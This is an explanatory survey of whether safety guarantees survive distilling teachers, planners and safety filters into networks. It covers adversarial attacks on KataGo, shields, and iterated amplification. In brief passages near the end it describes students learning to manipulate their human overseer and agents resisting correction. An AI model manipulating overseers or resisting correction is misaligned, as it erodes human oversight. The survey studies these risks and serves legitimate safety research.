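Cohen, Bengio and colleagues could not test their repair because nobody knew a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator. Kosoy suggested something like training several networks from different random starting points, treating them as the top set and asking the teacher when they disagree. The researcher who coined the term "inner alignment" objected that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that larger networks may vary even less. If ten networks all give a probability of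 0.01 to an action that the teacher never takes, their minimum is also 0.01, so the imitator can take the action without asking. The theorem rules this out only because the true policy is almost certain to stay in the top set, and there is no guarantee that any of the ten networks matches that policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

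Engineers could instead distil the finished cautious imitator into a single network, but a small average error would again not guarantee safety. The network could still take a rare dangerous action a thousand times as often as the teacher, whereas the safety theorem relies on an inequality that limits this factor to at most 2.

Another of Kosoy's suggestions was to train directly on this ratio in synthetic environments, where the true probabilities are known. The network can ask for a reward of 0, or make a prediction for a reward of

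1 − (1 − b) × max over actions a of (f(a) + c) / (π(a) + c),

where f(a) is the network's probability, π(a) is the true one, and b and c are small constants. A network that overestimates any action by too large a factor does better to ask. The constant c keeps the ratio finite, but it also hides errors in very small probabilities. With b = 0.1 and c = 10⁻⁶, a network that gives a probability of 10⁻⁷ to an action whose true probability is 10⁻⁹ still earns more by predicting than by asking. Designers would need to set c well below the smallest probability that matters to them, and the training environments would have to resemble the real one. The network would also have to revise its predictions as the teacher's answers arrived, because the limit on queries depends on those answers reducing the disagreement among candidates.

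## Can a fixed network copy a teacher that keeps learning?

The guarantees for the cautious imitator and many other idealized agents depend on continued learning. These agents' regret, or the number of times they ask for help, stays small because they revise their beliefs after every observation. A student trained on the teacher's actions at one stage copies only what the teacher had learned by then, so the teacher's guarantee may not hold for the student even if the copy is perfect.

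### What a snapshot loses

Laplace's rule is the Bayesian way to predict a coin when every bias seems equally likely at the start. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

A teacher that has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses therefore predicts 2/3. Suppose engineers distil the teacher at this point into a student that always answers 2/3. When it is distilled, the student's divergence from the teacher is zero.

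The student now meets a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. Compared with a predictor that knows the bias, its expected loss per toss is

0.2 × log(0.2 / (2/3)) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / (1/3)) ≈ 0.46 nats,

and this never falls. A learner that starts afresh on the new coin with Laplace's rule loses only about ½ log n − 0.5 nats in total over n tosses. After a million tosses, that is 6.4 nats, while the frozen student has lost about 460,000. Even the original teacher, which would carry its ten old tosses over to the new coin, would lose less than 5 nats more than the fresh learner, however long the run.

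A snapshot of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent could lose its T^(2/3) regret bound in the same way if the engineers copied the teacher while its beliefs about the environment were wrong. The student would also keep consulting the mentor at whatever rate the teacher had reached, but it would learn nothing from the answers.

### Training on whole histories

Laplace's rule applies the same formula to the updated counts after each toss, so a network with fixed weights can also learn if it reads all the tosses so far and computes the right function of them. To train such a network, designers draw a new coin bias at random for each training sequence and have the network predict every toss in turn, with logarithmic loss. After any history, the best prediction is the proportion of times that heads came next in the training data. If the biases are uniformly distributed, this proportion equals the prediction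 of Laplace's rule.

This method is called memory-based meta-learning. Training adjusts the weights across many tasks, and within a task only the network's memory or its context (the stretch of history it can read) changes. Pedro Ortega and colleagues gave the general result in 2019. As Grau-Moya and colleagues restate it, a fully trained network predicts the next symbol with probability

Σ P(task | history) × P(next symbol | history, task), summed over tasks,

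which is the Bayesian answer when the prior is the distribution of training tasks.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this on prediction problems and on bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. This similarity is encouraging for guarantees that depend on how an agent decides, such as yielding to a mentor when a value estimate is low. But the problems were small and had known Bayesian solutions, and a network may find a different shortcut on a harder problem.

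### Copying a learning algorithm

Meta-learning needs a distribution of tasks but no teacher. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, instead copied a teacher that was still learning. They ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first attempts to its final policy. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the preceding history. This is ordinary behaviour cloning except that the history covers several episodes, so the student has to predict how the teacher improves from one episode to the next. At test time the weights are fixed, and the student fills its context with its own attempts at a new task.

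In the Dark Room environment, an agent has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid. The student trained on 2000 learning histories and then improved over successive episodes on new goals. Laskin and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical student trained only on expert runs, which is a snapshot in the sense used here. The snapshot failed to explore in most environments. The two students differed most clearly when the researchers filled their contexts with episodes from a half-trained teacher. The snapshot stayed at roughly the level of those episodes, while the other student improved until it was nearly optimal. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

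They also copied UCB, a bandit algorithm whose regret provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. The bandits had ten arms and lasted 100 trials. The rewards were usually on odd-numbered arms in training and on even-numbered arms in testing. The student did nearly as well as UCB despite this change. However, 100 trials are too few to show that the student inherited UCB's regret bound, because a small constant loss per trial would be hard to see by then.

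Laskin and colleagues trained a student on only every tenth episode of each history, and it learned faster than its teacher. But if the teacher is slow because it explores cautiously or asks for help, a student trained this way may skip the steps that the teacher's safety guarantee depends on.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, an online critique, argues that the student may not have learned a general learning algorithm. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so a student could wander at random until it gets a reward and return to the same place in every later episode. The snapshot couldn't learn even this rule, because every episode in its training data ended in success and the rewards therefore gave it no information. Identifying one goal among 81 takes only log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. A harder environment, with an invisible key and door,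 has 6561 tasks, of which the student saw fewer than 2000 in training, but identifying one of them still takes only about 12.7 bits. The critique suggests that success on a very different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes after training on Dark Room, would be much stronger evidence.

### Runs longer than the training histories

Training histories are finite, and the loss doesn't depend on what the network does after they end. Any success beyond that point comes from the architecture and the kind of solution that training happens to find. In experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues on their simpler class of sources, LSTMs, recurrent networks that update a memory at every step, still predicted well on sequences of 1024 symbols, four times the training length.

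A student with a limited context also has linear regret. Suppose it applies Laplace's rule correctly but can read only the last m tosses. Once the context is full, it keeps losing about 1/(2m) nats per toss. With m = 1000, this comes to about 500 nats over a million tosses, which is still far less than the frozen student loses.

For a coin, the student could keep a running count of heads and tails and discard the tosses, because the counts contain everything the teacher needs. Other teachers may need the whole history or a very large summary of it. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent becomes wary of new schemes because of a long run of good rewards. A student that loses the record of those rewards may no longer be wary.

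### Tasks outside the training distribution

Even perfect meta-learning gives a guarantee only for tasks in the training distribution. Suppose the designers drew their coins only from biases between 0.5 and 0.9. As tosses of the coin with bias 0.2 accumulated, an exact Bayesian student would grow more certain that the bias was 0.5, the nearest value in that range. Once it settled there, it would lose 0.19 nats per toss.

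*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. The paper changes the training procedure so that agents respond to their own lack of knowledge, and reports that this worked in classic decision-making experiments. A student that recognised unfamiliar tasks could ask for help with them, but designers would need evidence that it also recognises kinds of novelty that were not in its training.

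Broader training is a more direct remedy. If 1 per cent of the training coins had biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an exact Bayesian student's total extra log loss while adapting to the coin with bias 0.2 would be about log 100, or 4.6 nats. Li and Teng prove a similar result for students that are only approximately Bayesian. Suppose no environment is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, and the student's forward KL divergence from the Bayesian predictor is at most η. The added squared error, averaged over the deployment environments, is then of order log C + Cη. For C = 100 and η = 0.01 bits, this is about 7.6, using base-2 logs and ignoring constants. If deployment includes an environment that never occurs in training, C is infinite and the bound does not limit the error.

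Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs, which in principle gives every computable environment some weight. They prove that designers can sample useful programs more often without losing this property, under mild conditions that include giving every program a positive probability. In the programming language they used, this increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold. But an environment whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight w of only about 2^(−K). Li and Teng's worst-case penalty is of order η/w, so at K = 30 it is about a billion times η.

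### Can imitation capture weeks of learning?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a fixed network trained by imitation cannot copy large amounts of learning. He imagines a transformer trained to imitate a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learner, as it improves at an Atari game over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer and let it play. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play in its training data, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves as the Q-network would.

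Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could copy a Q-network that keeps learning, because Solomonoff induction considers every program, including the Q-network's own learning algorithm. A trained transformer is limited to the functions its architecture can compute. With frozen weights, it would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what the Q-network does by changing its own weights millions of times. Byrnes grants that a transformer can imitate a few such updates. He thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a field covered in the model's training data, but not through years of developing an entirely new field.

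One reply is that a language model can write notes to itself. A transformer's layers limit how many sequential reasoning steps it can do before producing a token, but each new token can build on earlier ones. A commenter argued that the model could work out a new concept, write a clear explanation and then use that explanation as if it had updated its weights. Byrnes answered that the model has to make sense of the notes from scratch at every token, using the same weights and few layers. He proposed training a model on text without any linear algebra and then giving it a linear algebra textbook. He predicted that it could not build on the material, but said nobody had run the experiment. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes suited to its own layers, and the two did not agree.

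The depth problem is more serious for some teachers than for others. A Bayesian teacher with a fixed list of candidates calculates each candidate's weight by multiplying its prior weight by the probabilities that candidate gave to past observations. A network can calculate those probabilities in parallel and add their logarithms, so a longer history does not require more sequential steps. The difficulty is the number of candidates and the computation needed to run each one. In a deep Q-network, however, every update starts from the result of the previous one. Byrnes's objection therefore applies more strongly to copying trained reinforcement learners than to copying simple Bayesian agents, although a Bayesian agent that also plans may need many sequential steps to choose an action.

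Commenters also offered experiments as counterexamples. One had trained an LSTM to imitate UCB for 50 steps and found that it continued to learn up to step 100. Another cited OmniRL, a system trained on randomly generated decision problems, which adapted to unfamiliar benchmark tasks but did not outperform standard reinforcement-learning agents trained for those tasks. Byrnes remained sceptical of this line of research because a student can improve quickly by using strategies it has already seen the teacher discover. To distinguish this from real learning, he suggested cutting off the training histories well before the teacher reaches its best performance and checking whether the student exceeds anything in them. One commenter thought a paper had already shown a student doing this, but later conceded having misread its graph.

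The alternative is to let the student's weights change after deployment. Byrnes expects successful continual learning to take this form, with an explicit algorithm that updates the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that such methods may be closer than many people think, and warns of serious implications for alignment research that assumes frozen weights. However, any divergence from the teacher measured at the end of training describes only the student's initial network. A guarantee for the student would also have to cover the update rule and whatever data the student encounters. If designers use the teacher's update rule, the original theorem may help, but they then have to run the computation they wanted to avoid.

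## What is lost when a planner's safety checks are compressed into a policy network?

Many planners learn nothing while they run, so a student with fixed weights can in principle copy them. But a planner does most of its safety work at the moment of decision, and distillation replaces that work with a single pass through a network. Consider a delivery robot that chooses each movement as follows:

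1. It proposes several actions.
2. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each action would lead to.
3. It rejects any action whose predicted result breaks a constraint, such as staying half a metre away from people.
4. It takes the most useful action that remains.

The rejection in step 3 is a check the planner runs during search. The simplest way to distil this planner is behaviour cloning on a record of its final choices.

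The record shows that the robot turned left, but not that it considered going straight and rejected this because someone was stepping out of a doorway. In a new situation, the student outputs an action without predicting its result or comparing that result with the constraint. It also can't use extra time to test more actions or look further ahead, as the planner could, because it does the same amount of computation in an empty corridor as in a crowded one.

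### A check that matters once in 10,000 states

Suppose a safety check changes the planner's choice in 1 of every 10,000 states, and in the rest the most useful action already satisfies the constraint. A student that learns everything about the planner except the constraint will agree with the planner 99.99 per cent of the time, but will break the constraint in every state where the check changes the choice. If these states occur independently, about 10 per cent of 1,000-step runs contain at least one.

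Losing a planner's safety check may barely change the student's training loss. Suppose the check changes the planner's action in one state in 10,000. If the student gives the safe action a probability of 1 per cent in those states and copies the planner perfectly elsewhere, its average loss is only about 0.0005 nats per state above the planner's. A test on 10,000 random states has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the states where the check matters.

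Engineers can learn much more by logging every state where the safety check changes the planner's choice and testing the student on those states separately. If the student chooses safely in all 300 states tested, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such states. Collecting 300 takes about three million planner decisions. But the log covers only situations the planner reached, and a student that drifts closer to people than the planner did will encounter situations that are not in the log.

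### How AlphaZero trains a policy on its own search

AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), distils a planner into a network repeatedly. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability to each move, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes the loop in a recent system of the same kind:

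1. The search follows promising moves through a tree of continuations until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates its estimate for every move on the path.
3. After several hundred repetitions, the program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often.
4. After the game, the network trains to predict the share of visits that each move received and the final result. The new network then guides later searches.

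At each position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found for the move so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the policy's probability of choosing the move, N(a) counts visits to the move, N counts visits to the position, and c is a constant that Braun sets to 1.5.

Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.8 to a move that wins a pawn and 0.2 to a quieter one. The search finds a strong reply to the pawn-winning move, so it values that move at −0.5 and the quiet move at 0.1. If these values stay constant, the pawn-winning move receives about 55 of 800 visits, or 7 per cent. With 8000 visits, its share falls to about 2 per cent, so a longer search counts more heavily against the move. Training on visit shares also gives the network some information about rejected moves, which a record of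 final choices would leave out.

Even so, the trained policy is far weaker alone than with search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Ratings from the two studies are not comparable.

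| Program | Policy alone | With search | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 2470 | 400 |
| Leela Chess Zero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2858 | 400 |
| Braun's model (Braun) | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 |

The rating gap for Braun's model implies that the policy alone would score about one point in 9600 games against the full program. Adding just 100 simulations per move raised the policy's rating by about 800 points.

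### Chess without search

In a paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the move evaluations of a teacher, Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches. Stockfish evaluated every legal move for 50 milliseconds in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion values for training. The trained program played the move with the highest predicted value. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

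The student solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles and its teacher 99.8 per cent, so the student failed about 23 times as often. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 412 points below the teacher. Its online rating was 2299 against other programs, much lower than against people. The two groups of players are hard to compare, but Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Making the network deeper did not make up for the lack of search. In smaller models with a fixed number of parameters, puzzle accuracy stopped improving at about 16 layers.

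Ruoss and colleagues also had to add two checks by hand. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains only the current position. The program therefore tests whether a move would cause a third repetition and, if so, scores that move as a draw. It still cannot plan to avoid a repetition several moves ahead. The other check applies when several moves look certain to win, because the network might switch between plans and never finish the game. If the top five moves all score above 99 per cent, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

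Later work has narrowed the gap on some measures. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used a better loss for learning Stockfish's values, and its student solved puzzles as well as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations. But puzzle accuracy can improve without stronger play. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one training method raised it by about one percentage point without making the program play any better. Search also still helps recent models. According to *CHSM8* (2026), the program ChessLFM gains about 310 Elo from search but takes 30 times as long per move. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues used a better network to strengthen Leela's search instead of replacing it. This added more than 100 Elo, and Leela beat Stockfish in tournaments.

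### Blind spots that search does not remove

These ratings measure average strength, but a safety check has to work in the worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for failures in KataGo, a Go program trained the same way as AlphaZero, by training an adversary to beat a fixed copy of it.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1000 games.

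A new adversary, which amateur players could beat, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Against KataGo with the passing rule, it won all 1048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7 per cent when KataGo used 4096 visits per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. Against KataGo without the rule, it won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, where a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

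Search gives limited protection here because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. If the network misjudges every position in the tree, searching more positions does not correct the mistake until the search reaches the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo again after its developer had trained it on ring positions. A new adversary won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The team also built two defended programs and tested them at the same number of visits. One had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence, and lost 42 per cent of games to the last adversary in the series. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network, and lost 78 per cent. However, more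 search stopped some attacks almost completely. One adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4096.

The training distribution may be part of the cause. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that AlphaZero's training games start from the opening position and vary at random only in the first few moves, so they explore few of the possible later positions. Distilling KataGo's searched moves into a policy could therefore copy the blind spots and remove the partial protection that search gives. The passing rule protected KataGo completely against one attack because it calculates exactly whether passing is harmless, but it doesn't protect against attacks that use rings.

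### Keeping the check outside the network

Engineers can keep such exact rules by running them alongside the student. A shield is a program that monitors an agent's actions and corrects those that would violate a formal specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds one from the specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the agent works, so a shield for the planner could also protect its student. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. Shielding mainly requires at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

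*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its model gives a set of possible values for the environment's transition probabilities, and a policy counts as safe if it meets the specification with a required probability even for the worst values in the set. The paper proves that its shield allows all safe policies and no others. If designers estimate the set from samples, the guarantee also depends on the set containing the true values.

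For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a safety filter based on a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that measures how much distance the robot has left before it enters a safety margin around an obstacle. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. With α equal to 2 per second, a robot one metre from the margin may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 20 centimetres per second. At every step, the filter replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies this condition for all obstacles.

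Safety filters need computing time and information about other agents. The central filter in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) needed the position and proposed action of every robot in a team. Its computation time rose from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 for twenty, a third of the time available for each decision. A distilled policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot regardless of team size. Filters can also make agents too cautious. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a filter for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation uses worst-case assumptions about nearby traffic, so the drones slow down earlier and more often than they may need to. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a proof that an agent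 deployed with the same filter it was trained with can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints.

When the constraint is too complicated to calculate, engineers may train a network as the filter, which reintroduces approximation error. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned safety score to look for a safe action near the proposed one, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. *FAITH* (2026), which also uses a learned filter, warns that its theorem about the ideal filter does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller.

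### Distilling the filter itself

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter after training, and their experiments come close to a direct test of what distillation loses. They trained policies on simulated teams of three robots with the filter on, then tested them without it on teams of three and sixteen. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
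|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with the filter on | 98.3 | 100 |
| Imitating the filtered actions, weighted by how well they worked | 8.0 | 100 |
| Imitating the filter's answers, including in near-collision states | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Combining the previous two methods | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the filter corrected bad proposals before they had consequences, so a policy could propose driving into an obstacle and still get a good reward. Imitating the filtered actions, which is much like training on a planner's final choices, worked fairly well in familiar scenes. But the training data contained almost no near-collisions, and in crowded scenes every episode ended in one.

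The remedy was to generate states in which robots were close to obstacles or each other and moving closer, and to compute the filter's action in each, so no robot had to enter these states. In the crowded test, adding the reward-weighted imitation raised collisions from 2 to 7 per cent, but it also raised the share of robots that reached their goals from 92.6 to 99.6 per cent.

The combined method had no collisions in 1800 episodes across all the main training scenes when each robot used only local observations. If the episodes are independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 episodes. In tests with three to five real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

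Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots that control their speed directly. If the robots start outside the safety margins and the student's action never violates the filter's condition by more than v, then h never falls below −v/α, however long the run. With α equal to 2 per second and a margin of 5 centimetres, the student can violate the condition by just under 10 centimetres per second at every step without causing a collision. Errors do not build up because the effect of each one shrinks at every later step.

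This protection requires a limit on ν in every state the robots reach, which researchers have proved for some networks that imitate predictive controllers. If designers know only the average of ν² on the training states, the probability of colliding with a given obstacle at any one step is at most

C × (average of ν²) / (α × margin)²,

where C limits how much more common any set of states is in deployment than in training. With the same α and margin, a typical ν of 1 millimetre per second and C = 10, this is 0.001. Adding it up over 1000 steps gives 1, so the bound rules out nothing for a run of that length. The drones control acceleration instead of speed, and for them Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests because approximation errors in the corresponding theorem could use up most of the margin.

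### Training on rejected actions

A planner's record can include the actions it rejected. Ruoss and colleagues compared students that learned only Stockfish's best move with students that learned the value of every legal move. When trained on the same number of games, the best-move students solved 65.7 per cent of chess puzzles and the all-values students solved 83.3 per cent. Much of this advantage came from having more examples per game, but learning values still added about 250 Elo when both had the same number of examples.

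For a safety constraint, the planner could save the predicted margin of each candidate action. The delivery robot would record that one path passes 51 centimetres from a person and another passes 5 metres away. Both are allowed, but a small error matters only on the first. A student that predicts these margins can leave room for its own errors, for example by accepting only paths predicted to stay at least 70 centimetres from a person. This works only if its errors stay below 20 centimetres, and they may be larger in unfamiliar situations.

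Li and Teng reserve part of the training data for rare environments, and the same remedy suits states where the safety check mattered. Braun's chess system similarly favours positions where search substantially changed the network's move probabilities, while still drawing some positions at random. In the example of 1 state in 10,000, filling a tenth of the training data with such states would give them a thousand times their natural weight.

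### Calling the planner back

Another option is to use the student for most decisions and the planner for difficult ones. In Ruoss and colleagues' timing tests, the largest network took about 57 milliseconds per position and Stockfish about 1525. Calling Stockfish for 5 per cent of moves would bring the average to about 133 milliseconds. But those moves would each take more than a second and a half, which is too slow for a machine that must always react quickly.

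The harder problem is deciding when to call the planner. The student's confidence is an unreliable signal. KataGo, for example, was over 99 per cent confident in many of the positions it went on to lose. A simple outside test, such as whether anyone is within two metres of the robot, does not rely on the student's confidence but may call the planner too often. The test must also catch very rare cases. If the check matters in 1 state in 10,000 and the test catches 90 per cent of those states, 1 state in 100,000 remains unprotected, which affects about 1 per cent of 1000-step runs.

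### Answers without the reasoning

Language models can do a similar check in words. A developer gives the model a written safety policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to a request before answering. To save time, the developer may then train a second model on only the requests and final answers, so that it answers immediately.

Suppose a safety policy allows answers to questions about medicine doses unless the user seems to be at risk of self-harm. The teacher detects a worrying remark early in a long conversation, connects it with a later question about doses, and offers support instead of giving a dose. If such conversations are rare, a student that answers every dose question will still agree with the teacher almost all the time. The teacher can also apply a revised policy as soon as it receives one, whereas the student must be retrained.

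In Qin and colleagues' multilingual experiment, some of the benefit of extra context passed into the student's weights, but the experiment could not measure exceptions as rare as 1 in 10,000 requests. The robot results suggest adding training conversations close to the policy's boundary, such as pairs that differ only in the worrying remark. Developers can also have the slower model check the fast model's draft against the policy before the user sees it, though this takes up some of the time they had hoped to save.

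## Does safety survive repeated rounds of amplification and distillation?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a training cycle like AlphaZero's for tasks that have no rules or score, with a person in place of the search algorithm. The final student would be many copies removed from the person the designers trusted, so an error too small to matter in one round could matter after several.

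### The scheme

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, reduces it to one instruction that repeats:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is the person and A is the current student. Each round has four steps:

1. H receives a question that is hard to answer alone and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of A answer the subquestions, and H combines their answers. H and the copies together form the amplified system, which is the teacher for this round.
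3. Engineers train a new student to give the amplified system's answer directly, without any subquestions.
4. The new student replaces A.

In Cotra's example, H is a personal assistant who asks one copy of A to schedule meetings, another to order lunch and a third to balance the client's budget. At the start, A is useless, so H ignores it, and the first student learns to imitate H alone. If H then makes ten calls per question, the second student imitates a group of 11 people, the third a group of 111 and the sixth a group of 111,111.

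Cotra lists three conditions for repeated amplification and distillation to work. Distillation must produce a faster agent that behaves as its teacher would have, without acquiring goals of its own or losing anything the teacher cares about. Amplification must combine calls to an aligned agent, one that acts in its user's interests, into a system that is also aligned. Some people must also be able to keep solving harder problems by delegating.

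### How errors multiply

Let f be the probability that the student gives a bad answer. Suppose that an amplified answer uses ten calls, that one bad call always spoils it, and that each distillation adds a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. Then, to a close approximation,

f(new) = 10 × f(old) + 10⁻⁶.

The first student fails on one question in a million, the second on 11 and the third on 111. After six rounds the failure rate is about 11 per cent (10.5 per cent if the failures are independent, because some coincide). A seventh round would raise it to about 67 per cent. To keep the sixth student's rate at 10⁻⁶, engineers would have to limit the error from each distillation to about 9 × 10⁻¹².

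These figures assume that H never notices a bad answer. If H overlooks a share s of the bad answers, the multiplier falls from 10 to 10s. At s = 0.05, the failure rate never exceeds two in a million. At s = 0.1, it rises by one in a million per round, and above that it grows exponentially. In this example, H has to catch at least 90 per cent of bad answers to prevent exponential growth. Catching them probably becomes harder in later rounds, when the copies' answers summarize work that H could not have done.

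The added error must also stay at 10⁻⁶ on the subquestions H asks, which may be quite different from users' questions. A student trained only on users' questions could fail much more often when H calls it.

### Voting among copies

Christiano's answer to this growth is reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an action, and all three vote on the proposals. If each copy is bad with independent probability e, and two good copies always outvote a bad one, the group fails with probability

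3e² − 2e³,

which is about 3e² when e is small. With e = 10⁻⁶, this is three in a trillion. If H puts every subquestion to three copies, the failure rate follows

f(new) = 30 × f(old)² + 10⁻⁶.

The rate then stays almost exactly at 10⁻⁶ in every round, but this requires at least three times as many calls. The same rule keeps the rate bounded as long as each distillation adds an error of less than 1/120 (about 0.8 per cent).

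However, copies of one network have the same weights and differ only in their random choices. Suppose one question in a million makes the network fail every time. All three copies then fail together, so voting changes nothing and the failure rate again grows tenfold per round. If half of the failures are of this kind and voting removes the rest, the rate grows fivefold per round, and the sixth student fails on about 0.4 per cent of questions. Voting can even do harm, because a question that misleads each copy 90 per cent of the time misleads the majority 97 per cent of the time. Engineers could train three students from different random starting points, but a gap in their shared training data would affect all three.

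Christiano recognized this limit and treated questions that consistently cause bad behaviour, which he called attacks, as a separate problem. He proposed security amplification, which splits a complicated question into pieces so simple that none of them could contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ randomly generated queries would contain no attack on a careful person, but not that 10³⁰ would. A network that imitates a person may be easier to fool than the person. For instance, the Go-playing network KataGo lost to an adversary that human amateurs could beat. Splitting questions also makes the system worse at some tasks. If no copy may see a whole French sentence, translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system might only be able to recommend a dictionary.

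Voting works less well when there are many good answers. If each copy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, the good copies will rarely propose the same answer. Unless they can recognize each other's proposals as good, the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the question. Suppose a round of amplification makes failures ten times as common and a round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer. One round of voting then offsets two rounds of amplification, and the scheme makes progress only if those two rounds add more capability than the voting removes. Christiano considered it plausible, but not certain, that a condition of this kind holds.

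### Whether alignment can be preserved at all

The calculations above assume that we can define a bad answer the same way in every round. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept, because an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks given to the n-th student and P[n] the policies available to it. Armstrong accepts that engineers could probably keep the next student aligned on T[n] with P[n]. But they will use it on T[n+1] with P[n+1], and keeping it aligned there is a different and harder problem. Similarly, any distance between student and teacher that engineers measured on the old tasks may not hold on the new ones.

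Armstrong has little objection to the distillation step apart from the noise it may add. He worries more about pressures that build up over the rounds. Suppose H runs several copies and stops as soon as one proposes a plan that H likes. The next student learns to win H's approval quickly, and a few rounds later the students may be very good at manipulating H. This could happen even if each student copied its teacher faithfully, so keeping the divergence small in every round would not rule it out.

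A commenter replied that Christiano wants to pass on corrigibility, which means trying to help users and keep them in control, rather than a complete set of values. An agent with slightly wrong values might try to prevent people from correcting it, while an imperfectly corrigible agent might still help them find its mistakes, which would lower s in the calculation above. The commenter admitted that corrigibility could be just as hard to learn as values, and Armstrong said he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of it work. The commenter gave a reason to hope that errors will be correctable but did not estimate how many.

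Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, raised a related objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He argued that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. If good people carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands, their good intentions have no effect on what the program does. Amplification could then fail even if every distillation were perfect. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out harmful optimization together. He aimed to combine weak agents in ways that add capability without introducing it, and he hoped that experiments on simple tasks would show whether people can divide difficult work in this way.

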